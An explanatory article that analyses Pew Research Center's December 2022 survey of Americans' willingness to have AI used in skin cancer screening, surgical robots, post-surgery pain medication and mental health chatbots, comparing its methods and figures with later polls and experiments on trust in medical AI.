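# Pew's 2023 findings on four medical uses of AI: skin cancer screening, surgical robots, pain treatment and mental health chatbots

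## What did Pew ask, and which uses did Americans accept?

The Pew Research Center is a nonpartisan American research organization that takes no policy positions. In December 2022 it asked 11,004 U.S. adults about artificial intelligence (AI) in health care. Besides general questions, the survey covered four specific uses: programs that look for signs of skin cancer in images of the skin, robots that perform parts of an operation on their own, programs that help decide how much pain medication a patient gets after surgery, and chatbots that support a person's mental health. Pew asked people whether they would want each one used in their own care. Most (65%) would want the skin cancer programs. Majorities would not want the other three: 40% would want the robots, 31% the pain programs and 20% the chatbots.

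*60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (Tyson, Pasquini, Spencer and Funk, 2023) reported these results on February 22, 2023. Cary Funk directed Pew's science and society research at the time, and Alec Tyson was the team's associate director. Funk trained as a social psychologist, began her career in election polling at CBS News and has specialized in public understanding of science for more than two decades, according to the Aspen Institute, where she later became a senior advisor.

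OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Pew conducted its survey from December 12 to 18, so few Americans can have used ChatGPT much by then. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view emerging uses of artificial intelligence*, a companion article based on the same survey, mentions a "flurry of articles" about ChatGPT in the two months after the survey.

### The panel

All participants belonged to the American Trends Panel, Pew's standing online panel of U.S. adults. Pew recruits members at random, and people cannot volunteer. Since 2018 it has mailed invitations to household addresses drawn at random from a Postal Service list; before that it dialed random telephone numbers. Pew gives a tablet and an internet connection to people without internet access at home, and members can answer in English or Spanish. For this survey Pew offered each member between $5 and $20,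 with more for harder-to-reach groups.

Pew invited all 12,448 active panel members and got 11,004 usable interviews, a response rate of 88%. The cumulative response rate, which also accounts for people who never joined the panel or didn't stay active, was 4%. About 12% of the people Pew first approached answered a recruitment survey. Of those it then invited onto the panel, 71% agreed, and 49% of the people who agreed were still active in December 2022. Multiplying the four rates gives 0.12 × 0.71 × 0.49 × 0.88, or a little under 0.04.

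A 4 percent response rate biases the results only if the people who stayed differ from those who dropped out in ways that affect their answers. Pew corrects for the differences it can measure by weighting, which means counting some respondents more and others less until the sample matches the adult population. It weights on age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, party, religion, voter registration and several other traits, including frequency of internet use, which helps in a survey about technology. Pew can't weight on how people feel about AI or how much they trust their doctors, because no official statistics exist for either. People who keep answering online questionnaires for years may well be more comfortable with software than others of the same age and education. If so, the share of Americans who would refuse these uses of AI was somewhat higher than Pew found, but this is a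 guess that the survey can't test.

Pew Research Center describes the margin of error as the precision lost by not talking to everyone. For the full sample of 11,004 people, it is plus or minus 1.4 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of about 0.9 points. Pew's margin is larger because its results are weighted, and counting some people more than others reduces precision. The survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of roughly 4,900 people.

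### Two halves, two uses each

Pew asked each respondent about only two of the four medical uses, so the 1.4-point margin of error does not apply to those questions. It randomly assigned 5,511 people to the questions on skin cancer screening and mental health chatbots, and 5,493 to those on pain medication and surgical robots. Within each group, Pew shuffled which use came first and reversed the answer options for some respondents, so that order would not skew the totals.

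Halving the sample multiplies the margin of error by √2, or about 1.41, so a margin of 1.4 points becomes 2. Adults under 30 were the smallest age group, with only 930 people in the whole survey and a margin of 4.3 points. Their margin on any one of the four uses is about 6 points, compared with 3.5 for adults over 65. A gap between the youngest and oldest adults on any one use has to reach about 7 points before chance stops being a plausible explanation.

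This problem does not affect the ranking of the four uses. Random assignment means the two half-samples differ only by chance, so their answers can be compared, with a margin of error of just under 3 points. The two closest uses in the ranking, surgical robots at 40% and pain medication at 31%, are 9 points apart.

Pew split its sample, so nobody was asked about all four uses. The results therefore don't show how many of the people who would want AI in a skin cancer screening would also let a robot operate on them. Pew did ask the same 5,511 people about skin cancer screening and chatbots, the most and least popular uses. Of these, 65% would want AI in their screening, while 20% would want a chatbot and 1% skipped the chatbot question. Even if everyone in those last two groups also wanted AI in their screening, at least 44% of the half-sample accepted AI screening but rejected a chatbot.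 The gap in support therefore can't come only from some people accepting both uses and others rejecting both.

### The answers in full

Pew offered four answers to the question of whether people would want each use, and the published headline figures merge them into two.

| Use | Definitely want | Probably want | Probably not want | Definitely not want | "Would want," as Pew reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
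| Skin cancer screening | 17% | 48% | 24% | 10% | 65% |
| Surgical robots | 6% | 33% | 37% | 22% | 40% |
| Pain medication | 5% | 26% | 39% | 27% | 31% |
| Mental health chatbots | 4% | 16% | 41% | 38% | 20% |

Some of Pew's totals differ by one point from the sum of their parts because Pew adds the exact shares before rounding. In the row for robots, 6 and 33 make 39, but Pew reports 40. If the exact figures were, say, 6.4% and 33.3%, each would round down, but their sum of 39.7% would round up. Rounding also explains the totals on the refusing side for skin cancer, where the parts sum to 34 and Pew reports 33, and for pain medication, where they sum to 66 and Pew reports 67.

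Seven in ten people answered "probably" one way or the other about skin cancer screening and about surgical robots. Nearly three-quarters of those who would want AI used in their skin cancer screening said "probably." Refusals were firmer. About four in ten of those who turned down the robots or AI for pain treatment did so definitely, as did almost half of those who turned down chatbots. Counting only definite answers, 17% of people supported AI in skin cancer screening and 10% opposed it, while 4% supported chatbots and 38% opposed them.

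Some of those "probably" answers must come from people with no real opinion, because Pew offered no "not sure" option on this question and only 1% or 2% left it blank. Pew did offer "not sure" on a neighboring question, which asked whether each use was a major advance, a minor advance or no advance for medical care or mental health support. There, 30% chose it for robots, 34% for skin cancer screening, 40% for pain medication and 47% for chatbots. A person can be unsure whether a technology is an advance and still be sure they don't want it. But since nearly half couldn't judge whether chatbots were an advance, the 79% who didn't want one probably include many people who are unfamiliar with them. Pew added a "not sure" option to a later version of its general question about comfort with medical AI, and 10% chose it (Pasquini 2026, *Appendix*).

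A "not sure" option would have mattered most for skin cancer screening and surgical robots, where the "probably" answers were most numerous. The majority for AI in skin cancer screening could have dropped below half if more than about a third of the "probably want" group had chosen "not sure". The majority against robots was smaller, so fewer people would have had to switch. The majority against chatbots would have disappeared only if a very large number had switched. This doesn't make the reported figures wrong, but they are stated preferences about an imagined situation, and most people held them loosely.

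### Four uses beside one general question

Before asking about the four uses, Pew asked all 11,004 respondents how they would feel if their own doctor or other provider relied on AI for tasks such as diagnosing an illness or suggesting a treatment. Sixty percent would be uncomfortable, including 23% who would be very uncomfortable. Thirty-nine percent would be comfortable, but only 7% very comfortable. Asked how this use of AI would affect patients' health outcomes, 38% expected better outcomes, 33% expected worse ones and 27% expected little difference. Answers to this question had hardly changed when Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) repeated it in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*.

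The 60% went into the title of the report. On its own it is a poor guide to the specific answers. Someone who knew only that figure would predict the response to surgical robots almost exactly, miss the chatbots by a wide margin and get skin cancer screening backward. (The plain average of the four "would want" figures happens to be 39%, the same as the share who were comfortable in general. Pew picked the four uses, and another four would have given another average.)

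One problem with the general question is that it asks about diagnosis and treatment together, so respondents who liked the idea of AI in diagnosis but not in treatment had to settle on a single answer. It also speaks of a provider who "relied on" AI, which some people may have heard as a doctor handing over the decision. The skin cancer question asked only whether respondents would want AI "to be used" in their screening. Pew did not vary these phrases experimentally, so the size of their effect is unknown.

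Summarizing the answers to the general questions, Funk called Americans "largely cautious about the use of AI in their own care" but said they leaned toward optimism about medical errors and equitable treatment, in a statement carried by the technology news site IT-Online. Tyson and colleagues report that 40% thought AI would reduce the mistakes providers make, while 27% thought it would add to them. Seven in ten saw racial or ethnic bias in medicine as at least a minor problem, and within that group 51% expected AI to ease it and 15% expected AI to make it worse. However, 75% worried more that providers would adopt AI too fast than too slowly. "Largely cautious" also fairly describes views on three of the four medical uses, all but skin cancer screening.

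### Reasons Pew did not ask for

Pew did not ask people why they would or would not want any of the four uses. Elsewhere in the survey, it asked half the sample to explain in their own words why AI would improve, worsen or leave unchanged the problem of racial and ethnic bias in medicine, and Pew's staff sorted the replies into categories. Any explanation, including Pew's, of why Americans accepted AI for skin cancer screening and refused the other three uses is inferred from answers to other questions.

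Tyson and colleagues mostly describe how people's views fit together without claiming that one causes another. They call the wish for AI in skin cancer screening "consistent with" the belief that it would make diagnoses more accurate, and the reluctance over pain treatment "in line with" people's doubts that it would help. But when they discuss the general discomfort, they call doubts about health outcomes "one factor in these views," which is a causal claim. It may be true, but a single survey cannot establish it, because a person who dislikes the idea of AI in the clinic for some other reason may also predict bad results when asked.

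Tyson offered further explanations in an interview for Christensen's CNN story, *Most Americans are uncomfortable with artificial intelligence in health care, survey finds*. He said that the public did not yet know these technologies well, and that health is personal and high-stakes. He added that, in Pew's earlier surveys, people tended to support AI as an aid to human judgment and resist it as the final decision-maker. These explanations are all reasonable, and the answers on each use showed at least some effect of familiarity. The CNN story also confuses wanting the technology with expecting it to be more accurate. It reports that 65% of people thought AI could improve the accuracy of a skin cancer diagnosis, but 65% is the share who would want it. The share who expected better accuracy was 55%, so some people would want the technology without believing that it would improve accuracy.

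Pew's questions also provide more evidence for inference about some of the four uses than others. Pew asked about expected benefit for only two of them, namely whether AI would make skin cancer diagnoses more accurate and whether it would make pain treatment better. For chatbots, it asked instead who should be allowed to use them. It asked no such follow-up about surgical robots, and the closest substitute is the question about whether they are an advance for medical care.

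## Why did most people want AI in skin cancer screening?

A program that looks for skin cancer learns from thousands of photographs that doctors have labeled as cancer or not cancer. It assigns each picture a label, and the training software adjusts the program whenever the label is wrong. Given a new picture, the program calculates how closely a spot resembles the cancers in its training set and flags the spot if the score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, the program catches more cancers, but more people with harmless moles are sent for a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for a laboratory to examine.

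Pew told respondents that AI can review many images of skin with and without cancer and learn to identify patterns, and that "it is designed to detect skin cancer in patients." The report by Tyson and colleagues describes the tools as flagging areas for testing, but respondents didn't see that description. Pew also didn't tell them that a biopsy would follow or that a doctor would check the result, so the 65% who would want AI in their screening had to imagine what happens after the program finds something.

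### Most people expected better accuracy

Over half of respondents (55%) thought AI would make skin cancer diagnoses more accurate, while 13% thought it would make them less accurate and 30% expected little difference. Respondents were far more optimistic about this than about whether medical AI in general would improve patients' health, on which they split almost evenly. The expected gain in accuracy is the most obvious reason 65% wanted AI used in their screening, but it can't be the only one, because at least 10% of respondents wanted it without expecting better accuracy. At least 17% didn't want it even though they expected diagnoses to be at least as accurate as before.

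The first group expected little difference, so they had no strong reason to object to a second look at a mole. The second group must have had some other objection.

Being impressed by the technology explains less of the support for AI screening. Pew found that 45% of people considered AI skin cancer detection a major advance for medical care. The same share said this of surgical robots, but only 40% would want them. Familiarity can't explain the majority either, because 77% had heard nothing about AI skin cancer detection, and 62% of that group still wanted it.

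### Support by group

Most men and women, and most people in every age, education and racial group that Tyson and colleagues report, would want AI used in their skin cancer screening. The table shows these answers beside those to the general question about a provider relying on AI.

| Group | Would want AI in skin cancer screening | Comfortable with a provider relying on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 72% | 46% |
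| Women | 58% | 33% |
| Ages 18-29 | 72% | 44% |
| Ages 30-49 | 67% | 42% |
| Ages 50-64 | 62% | 35% |
| Ages 65 and over | 59% | 35% |
| Postgraduate degree | 74% | 47% |
| College degree | 75% | 42% |
| Some college | 64% | 37% |
| High school or less | 57% | 36% |
| White | 65% | 37% |
| Black | 57% | 38% |
| Hispanic | 69% | 43% |

The gap between men and women is about the same in both columns, so it probably reflects attitudes to medical AI in general and has little to do with skin cancer. The gap by education is much wider for skin cancer screening. College graduates were 18 points more likely than people with a high school education or less to want AI used in their screening, but only 6 points more comfortable with medical AI in general. They may have had more confidence in this particular technology, but Pew did not publish expected accuracy by education.

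Black adults were as comfortable as White adults with medical AI in general but 8 percentage points less likely to want it in their skin cancer screening.

### Black adults and accuracy on darker skin

Alongside the figure for Black adults, Tyson and colleagues note that experts have questioned how accurate these systems are on darker skin, linking to a November 2021 Guardian article. The concern stems from the images used to train the systems. *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (Wen et al., 2021) reviewed 21 open collections containing more than 100,000 images. Only 2,436 images had a record of the patient's skin type. Of those, ten showed brown skin and one showed dark brown or black skin. The unlabeled images may include more, but a developer who used these collections could not have checked.

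*Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) tested three existing programs on 656 images chosen to cover a range of skin tones. The programs did much worse than in their original tests, and worse on dark skin than on light skin. Dermatologists who looked at the same images also did worse on dark skin. Further training on the new images closed the programs' gap between light and dark skin. The problem was therefore real when Pew ran its survey, but it came largely from the choice of training data, which developers can fix. Results for three older programs are also weak evidence of how a newer one performs.

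Pew did not test whether this problem caused the 8-point gap in its survey, and its other results give some reasons to doubt it. Few people had heard of the technology, so few can have known about its record on darker skin. Black adults were also 8 points less likely than White adults to want surgical robots (32% against 40%), though skin tone has no obvious bearing on the result of robotic surgery. But they were more likely than White adults to want AI in their pain treatment (33% against 28%) and to want a mental health chatbot (24% against 15%).

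Another possibility is that skin cancer screening matters less to many Black adults. Melanoma, the deadliest common skin cancer, is more than 20 times as common among White Americans as among Black Americans, according to the American Cancer Society. Pew asked people to imagine that they were getting screened, which should reduce this effect but may not remove it. Some Black adults may also distrust medicine because of their experience with it, and could suspect that a new medical tool was built with other patients in mind even if they hadn't read about image datasets.

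Pew's questions about racial bias offer some support for that last idea. Among Black adults, 64% called bias based on a patient's race or ethnicity a major problem in medicine, compared with 42% of Hispanic and 27% of White adults. Among Black adults who saw bias as a problem, 40% thought AI would reduce it and 25% thought AI would worsen it. Among all adults who saw it as a problem, the figures were 51% and 15%.

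Among those who expected an improvement, 36% said that AI is more neutral or consistent than people, and another 28% said that it isn't biased by a patient's characteristics, including some who thought it would be blind to race. Among those who expected things to get worse, 28% said that AI reflects human bias or that its training data can. The same share of those who expected no change cited bias in the data or in the people who build AI.

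The skeptics had the better argument about bias in skin cancer programs. A program whose only input is a picture of skin can't exclude skin color, and it can be perfectly consistent and still make more mistakes on one group of patients. The optimists may be right about other kinds of bias, such as a doctor taking one patient's complaint less seriously than another's.

### Did people assume that a doctor would decide?

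Tyson's explanation, that the public likes AI as an aid to human judgment and dislikes it as the final decision-maker, fits skin cancer screening well. A screening result is a reason for further examination, and most people know that a doctor normally does it. KION, a California television station, noted in its coverage of the survey that radiologists had also used AI for years to search X-rays and CT scans for cancer.

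Pew's descriptions of the other uses partly support this explanation. Respondents read that the surgical robots would perform parts of surgery "on their own" and that the chatbots respond without a human's involvement. But the description of pain treatment counts against it. Pew told people that AI would "help decide" how much medication they got, which leaves room for a doctor, and only 31% wanted it. Most people may need human review to accept a medical use of AI, but implying it was not enough for pain treatment.

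Pew asked about human review directly in June 2026, in a survey of 3,488 adults from the same panel. *Methodology* (Pasquini, 2026) reports a response rate of 86%, a cumulative response rate of 3% and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. For each of eight health care tasks, respondents said whether they were open to AI doing it with a human's final review, open to AI doing it alone, or not open to AI doing it at all.

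People preferred human review even for translation, one of the most accepted tasks. Yam and colleagues found that 52% were open to AI translating for patients with human review, 26% were open to it translating alone and 12% wanted no AI at all. About half or more would accept AI analyzing scans and explaining lab results if a person reviewed the work, and CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* puts support for supervised analysis of scans and lab tests at more than half. Support was lower for diagnosis, and few people were open to AI making diagnoses on its own. Insurance claims drew the most opposition, with 46% wanting AI to have no part in the decision and 5% willing to let it decide alone.

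These results favor Tyson's explanation, since people were more open to AI examining a scan than to AI making the diagnosis, and they generally wanted a person to make the final decision. But the results are only an indirect test of the 2022 answers. In a related question in the same survey, Pew Research Center (2026) gave X-rays and MRI images as examples of medical scans, and a hospital scan differs from a photograph of a mole. Being "open to" AI doing a task is also a weaker commitment than wanting it in one's own care. A direct test would describe the skin cancer program to two random groups, tell only one that a doctor checks every result, and compare the answers.

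If people accept AI more readily for medical images, it is probably not because they consider analyzing scans a minor technical step. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 81% said that a provider should tell them when AI analyzes their scans. The same share said so about a diagnosis, and 64% about prescription refills.

It may also matter who does the reviewing. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), a summary by the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, reports that only 26% of people had high confidence in how doctors handle AI in health care, while 34% had some and 25% had little or none. Confidence in insurers, AI companies and government was lower, with at least half of people having little or none.

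In the United States, practice has been close to what most people seem to want. In January 2024 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps primary care doctors decide whether to refer patients with suspicious spots to a dermatologist. It measures how light scatters in the skin and does not use photographs. The FDA does not allow doctors to rely on it alone for a diagnosis, and it required the company to test the device further in groups that had few melanomas in the original studies. Britain has gone further with an image-based program called DERM, which can clear some patients without a dermatologist's review. In 2025 NICE, Britain's health technology adviser, conditionally recommended DERM for patients whom family doctors had referred urgently with suspected skin cancer. NICE asked for more evidence, including on people with black or brown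 skin.

American patients may not get to choose whether their provider uses AI. In June 2026, 54% told Pew they had not too much say or none, while 17% thought they had quite a bit or a great deal.

### Views since 2022

Pew did not repeat the skin cancer question in that survey, so it is unknown whether 65% would still want AI used in their screening. It did repeat the two general questions. The share of people uncomfortable with AI in their own care was 60% in both years, while the share comfortable with it fell from 39% to 30%.

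Much of that fall may come from the new "not sure" option, which 10% chose. The fall is almost the same size as that group, as one would expect if people who had leaned weakly toward "comfortable" chose "not sure" instead. But the data also fit another explanation, that "not sure" drew people from both sides while real discomfort grew. If those 10% would otherwise have split like everyone else, 33% would have been comfortable in 2026 and 67% uncomfortable, a real change of about 6 points.

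The question about patients' health allows a better comparison because it offered the same answer choices in both years. Its totals barely changed, with 37% expecting better outcomes in 2026 and 36% expecting worse. However, a separate poll for Ohio State University's medical center points to a real decline. HealthDay's *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (2026) reports that the share open to AI in their own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. Ohio State's Ravi Tripathi compared this to the usual hype cycle of a new technology.

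Some groups' views also moved sharply in opposite directions, even though Pew's overall totals were stable. Among adults under 30, the share expecting worse outcomes rose from 29% to 45%, and the share expecting better ones fell from 44% to 31%. Among adults 65 and over, the share expecting better outcomes rose from 34% to 42%. Pessimism also grew by 11 points among Hispanic adults and 12 points among Black adults.

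The "not sure" option can't explain the change among young adults. It wasn't offered on the outcomes question, and adding it to the comfort question could only have lowered the share who chose "uncomfortable." Pasquini reports that this share was 68% among young adults in 2026, up from 56%. In 2022, adults under 30 were the age group most likely to want AI in skin cancer screening, at 72%. If their view of that use has followed their view of medical AI in general, the age pattern in the table may since have flattened or reversed.

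## Why did most people refuse AI in surgery and pain treatment?

Pew told respondents that developers were working on robots with AI that could "perform parts of surgery on their own" with precise and steady movements. Hospitals already had surgical robots in 2022, but surgeons controlled every movement of the common ones. American hospitals have used the best known, the da Vinci, since 2000. The surgeon sits at a console, watches a magnified view from a camera inside the patient and moves two hand controls. The robot copies those movements with small instruments, scaling them down and filtering out tremor.

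In an autonomous surgical robot, software takes over the surgeon's part. It has to recognize tissue in the camera image, choose where to cut or stitch, and adjust as the tissue shifts. Bone is easier to operate on because it keeps its shape, and surgeons have long used machines such as ROBODOC, which mills a cavity in bone along a path the surgeon planned from a scan.

For soft-tissue surgery, Tyson and colleagues link to a January 2022 Johns Hopkins announcement about a robot that had stitched together two ends of intestine in four pigs, with better results than surgeons got on the same task. The software generated plans, a person chose among them, and the robot carried them out. In July 2025 a Johns Hopkins team reported that a newer robot, which had learned from videos of surgeons, could clip and cut the duct and artery that must be severed before a gallbladder is removed. It completed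 all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders from dead pigs, though more slowly than a surgeon. It used da Vinci arms, so the same hardware can work with or without a surgeon at the controls. Operating on a living patient would be harder, because a dead organ doesn't bleed or move with breathing.

Many respondents probably had surgeon-controlled robots in mind. Fifty-nine percent had heard at least a little about "surgical robots with AI," far more than had heard of any other use in the survey. Autonomous robots were still almost entirely experimental then, while surgeons were doing more than a million operations a year with da Vinci machines. Pew's wording also left room for confusion, because the words "on their own" appeared in the description and in the question about whether the robots were an advance, but not in the question about whether people would want them. If some respondents pictured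 a surgeon at the controls, support for a robot that works alone was probably below 40%.

### A major advance that people didn't want for themselves

Among all respondents, 59% would not want robots used in their own surgery, though 45% called them a major advance for medical care. People who had heard of surgical robots were more favorable, with 49% not wanting them and 56% calling them a major advance. In that group, 78% considered the robots a major or minor advance, so at least 27% thought they were an advance but wouldn't want them in their own surgery.

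People can consider surgical robots an advance for medicine and still want other patients to try them first. A robot is an advance if it helps patients on average, or will do so once it works properly. The other question was about the respondent's own surgery, and Pew had just told people that the robots were still in development.

Men were more willing than women to have the robots in their surgery, by 47% to 33%. The gap was about as wide for skin cancer screening and for medical AI in general. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 49% would want the robots, compared with 31% of those with a high school education or less. Age made almost no difference, with 38% to 41% of each age group wanting them. Younger adults were more willing than older ones to accept the skin cancer and pain programs, and it isn't clear why robots were an exception.

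### Pain programs and the fear of too little medication

Pew told respondents that AI could help decide how much pain medication patients get after major surgery, and that the programs were "designed to limit the abuse of pain medications." This stated aim was to prevent misconduct by patients, whereas the stated aims of the other three uses were things a patient would want: finding cancer, operating steadily or supporting mental health.

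Someone who expects a week of severe pain and doesn't intend to misuse pills gains little from such a program and might get less relief because of it. That person could refuse it without distrusting AI, and might equally refuse a strict hospital rule applied by a doctor. In their report, Tyson and colleagues give a more appealing description that respondents didn't see. It mentions predicting which patients are at high risk of severe pain and which could benefit from treatments other than opioids.

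The fear of undertreatment has some basis. Tyson and colleagues link to a 2021 *Wired* article by Maia Szalavitz about NarxCare, software that scores a patient's overdose risk using state records of controlled-drug prescriptions. Szalavitz describes a woman with endometriosis whose hospital stopped giving her opioids and whose gynecologist then dropped her as a patient. The woman traced her high score to drugs veterinarians had prescribed for her pets.

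Pew described AI that would help decide how much pain medication a patient gets, which goes further than either NarxCare or AvertD. NarxCare produces a risk score and leaves the dose to the doctor. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned in November 2022 that no one had validated such scores against outcomes like overdose, and that they should not replace clinical judgment. In December 2023 the FDA approved AvertD, which combines 15 genetic variants into a risk score for opioid addiction, although the agency's outside advisers had voted 11 to 2 against the test. Doctors can use it before a patient first takes opioid pills for short-term pain, for example after planned surgery.

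Only 26% of respondents thought the AI pain programs would improve patients' treatment, while 32% thought they would make it worse and 40% expected little difference. The share expecting a benefit was 29 points lower than for skin cancer screening, and the share who would want the technology was 34 points lower. Expected benefit may well be the main difference between the two. But at least 32% of respondents refused the pain programs without expecting worse treatment, compared with at least 17% for skin cancer screening. Some who refused the pain programs may have seen no reason to accept a check on their medication that wouldn't improve their care.

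Differences between groups were modest. The programs appealed to 34% of men and 28% of women, and to 37% of adults under 30 and 27% of those 65 and over. Hispanic adults (38%) were more willing than White adults (28%), with Black adults (33%) in between. This fits poorly with the idea that people refused because they feared undertreatment, since Black and Hispanic adults had more reason to fear it. Researchers have repeatedly found that American doctors give Black and Hispanic patients less pain medication than White patients with similar complaints. Perhaps some of them hoped that a program would treat them more fairly than a doctor had.

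More recent polling suggests that people would be wary of AI in pain treatment even without any mention of drug abuse. In Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults, 62.9% would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines, close to the 67% who refused the pain programs in 2022.

### How much does unfamiliarity explain?

In Christensen's CNN story, Tyson's first explanation was that the public was still getting to know these technologies. The survey offers a way to check this, because Pew asked people how much they had heard about each use, then whether they would want it.

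| Use | Share familiar with it | Would want it, among the familiar | Would want it, among the unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 22% | 75% | 62% |
| Surgical robots | 59% | 50% | 24% |
| Pain medication | 22% | 47% | 27% |
| Mental health chatbots | 31% | 28% | 16% |

For all four uses, people who had heard of the use were more willing to have it. About half of those who had heard of surgical robots would want them, compared with about a quarter of those who hadn't, and the shares were similar for AI pain treatment. The main difference between the two is that far more people had heard of the robots.

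If only 22% of people had heard of the surgical robots, the same share as for the pain programs, and support stayed at 50% among those who had heard of the robots and 24% among those who hadn't, overall support for the robots would be 0.22 × 50 + 0.77 × 24, or about 30%. (The shares add up to 99% because 1% didn't answer.) Actual support for the pain programs was 31%, so familiarity can account for the whole 9-point gap between the two uses.

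Familiarity can't explain why skin cancer screening had the most support or why chatbots had the least. Screening was exactly as unfamiliar as the pain programs but had twice the support. Even people who had heard nothing about AI screening were more willing to have it than people familiar with any of the other uses were to have those. Chatbots were more familiar than the pain programs but less popular. If 59% of people had heard of chatbots, the same calculation would raise their support only from 20% to about 23%.

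The calculation also assumes that people who gained or lost familiarity would answer like those already in their new group, which is doubtful. The 40% who had heard nothing about surgical robots were a minority and may have been less interested in technology or medicine than average, while the 77% who had heard nothing about pain programs were most of the country. Applying the first group's views to the general public may therefore make the robots look less popular than they would be.

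For the same reason, the table doesn't show that informing people would persuade them. People who like technology read more about it, and education may increase both knowledge and acceptance. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a nationally weighted survey by ARISE, a medical AI research network. Of people who had already used AI for health care, 36.6% trusted it "a lot" or "a great deal" to interpret lab or imaging results, compared with 10.4% of those who hadn't. But college graduates were more likely to have used it than high school graduates (46.5% against 22.9%). The researchers say they can't tell whether use led to trust or trust led to use.

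The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, a 2025 study of more than 13,000 patients, found that 48.5% were confident that AI would improve health care, compared with 77.3% of the 211 who considered themselves AI experts. People who call themselves AI experts probably chose the subject because they thought well of it.

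A better test is to give people information and see whether their views change. Michael Sobolev and Patrycja Sleboda did something close to this in research described in TUN's *Most Patients Trust Doctors Over AI, but Welcome Cancer-Detecting Tech*. After seeing an example of a tool that detects early signs of cervical cancer, many participants moved toward seeing AI as promising. However, cancer detection is the kind of use that people in Pew's survey already liked, and an example of a robot cutting tissue might have had the opposite effect. Familiarity with AI in general hasn't made Americans more comfortable with it in medicine either. After four years of ChatGPT and its rivals, the share uncomfortable with a provider relying on AI was still 60% in 2026.

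### Polls on AI that a doctor can overrule

Tyson also suggested that people resist AI when it makes the final decision. This could matter especially in surgery, because a patient under anesthesia can't object and depends on someone else to step in. Pew's description of the surgical robots didn't mention a surgeon who could do so.

In a November 2026 Gallup poll, over half of Americans were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). Doctors and nurses seem to underestimate patients' comfort. Only 36% of primary care clinicians thought their patients were comfortable, 20 points below the share of patients who were (Yesil, 2026, *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*).

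Gallup's majority seems to contradict both Pew, which found 60% uncomfortable a few months earlier, and the ARISE survey, in which only about a quarter of people were comfortable with providers using AI. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the wording of the questions. Respondents could have taken Pew's phrase "relied on" to mean that the doctor hands over the decision, which Gallup's wording ruled out.

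The ARISE survey also differs in that nearly a third of its respondents were neutral. Pew's 2022 question had no neutral answer, so people without a firm view had to pick a side. About 41% of ARISE respondents would have been comfortable if the neutral third had split evenly, and about 37% if they had split in the same proportions as everyone else. Pew's figure in 2022 was 39%. The match may be partly luck, since the questions differed in other ways too, but it shows that one survey can find a quarter of people comfortable and another two-fifths when public opinion is much the same.

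### What the experiments add

Polls with different wordings also differ in their samples and dates, so experiments that randomly vary one scenario are better evidence.

The best-known experiments on this subject appear in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge. In one, the researchers offered students a free stress assessment. Healthcare Dive reports that 40% accepted when a doctor would do the assessment and 26% when a computer would. The researchers had told both groups that the provider was right in 82% to 85% of past cases, so the students weren't responding to a difference in accuracy. The students were also making a real decision, whereas Pew measured only stated preferences.

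Longoni and colleagues attributed the resistance to people's worry that AI will overlook what is unique about their case, which they called "uniqueness neglect." The resistance disappeared when the AI's care was personalized, when it was for someone else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision. The exception for other people's care fits Pew's finding that some people called surgical robots an advance but didn't want one for themselves. But most people also refused the pain programs, which would only "help decide" the dose, and that doesn't fit the exception for AI that supports a doctor.

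Uniqueness neglect may still help explain why most people refused the pain programs. No instrument measures pain directly, so doctors depend on what patients tell them, and patients may doubt that a program will accept their account. *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare* cites experiments in which people welcomed algorithmic advice on objective medical questions, and reading a skin image seems more objective than judging how much someone hurts.

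Later experiments found that resistance depends heavily on what people know about the AI. In *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson et al., 2023), people chose between a human doctor and an AI clinic, and only 52.9% chose the doctor. More chose the AI when they learned it was more accurate, or when their own doctor steered them toward it.

*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) compared how much people value accuracy with how much they value human review. The researchers asked 3,000 U.S. adults to imagine having a rash that an AI program would diagnose from a photograph. Each person chose between two visits six times. The visits varied at random in how accurate the AI was, whether a clinician was present, who had certified the program and what data had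 trained it.

People were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present. Compared with AI that was worse than a general practitioner, AI as good as one added 19.1 points, AI as good as a specialist added 24.8, and AI better than a specialist added 32.5. FDA approval added 11.1 points. On average, people would rather have specialist-level AI without a clinician than poor AI with a clinician present. Women trusted the AI visits less than men did but gave the same weight to each feature, which fits the idea that the gender gap over robots reflects a general wariness of medical AI.

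Pew's respondents didn't know how often the robots succeeded, and evidence that a robot did better than surgeons might have changed many answers. But a rash is a minor problem, and people may want a human present much more when a mistake could kill them. The experiment also can't show how many people would have refused AI altogether, because every visit in it involved AI.

Jiang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *More AI, Less Care-Seeking?*, compared doctors who used AI with one who didn't. They randomly gave 2,790 people in China one of seven accounts of a visit to a family doctor for a persistent headache, then asked whether they would stay with that doctor, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.94 when the doctor used no AI. When the doctor used a general-purpose chatbot, the average was 5.24 if the chatbot only organized records, 5.19 if it suggested a diagnosis that the doctor insisted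 on checking, and 4.16 if the doctor followed its plan completely.

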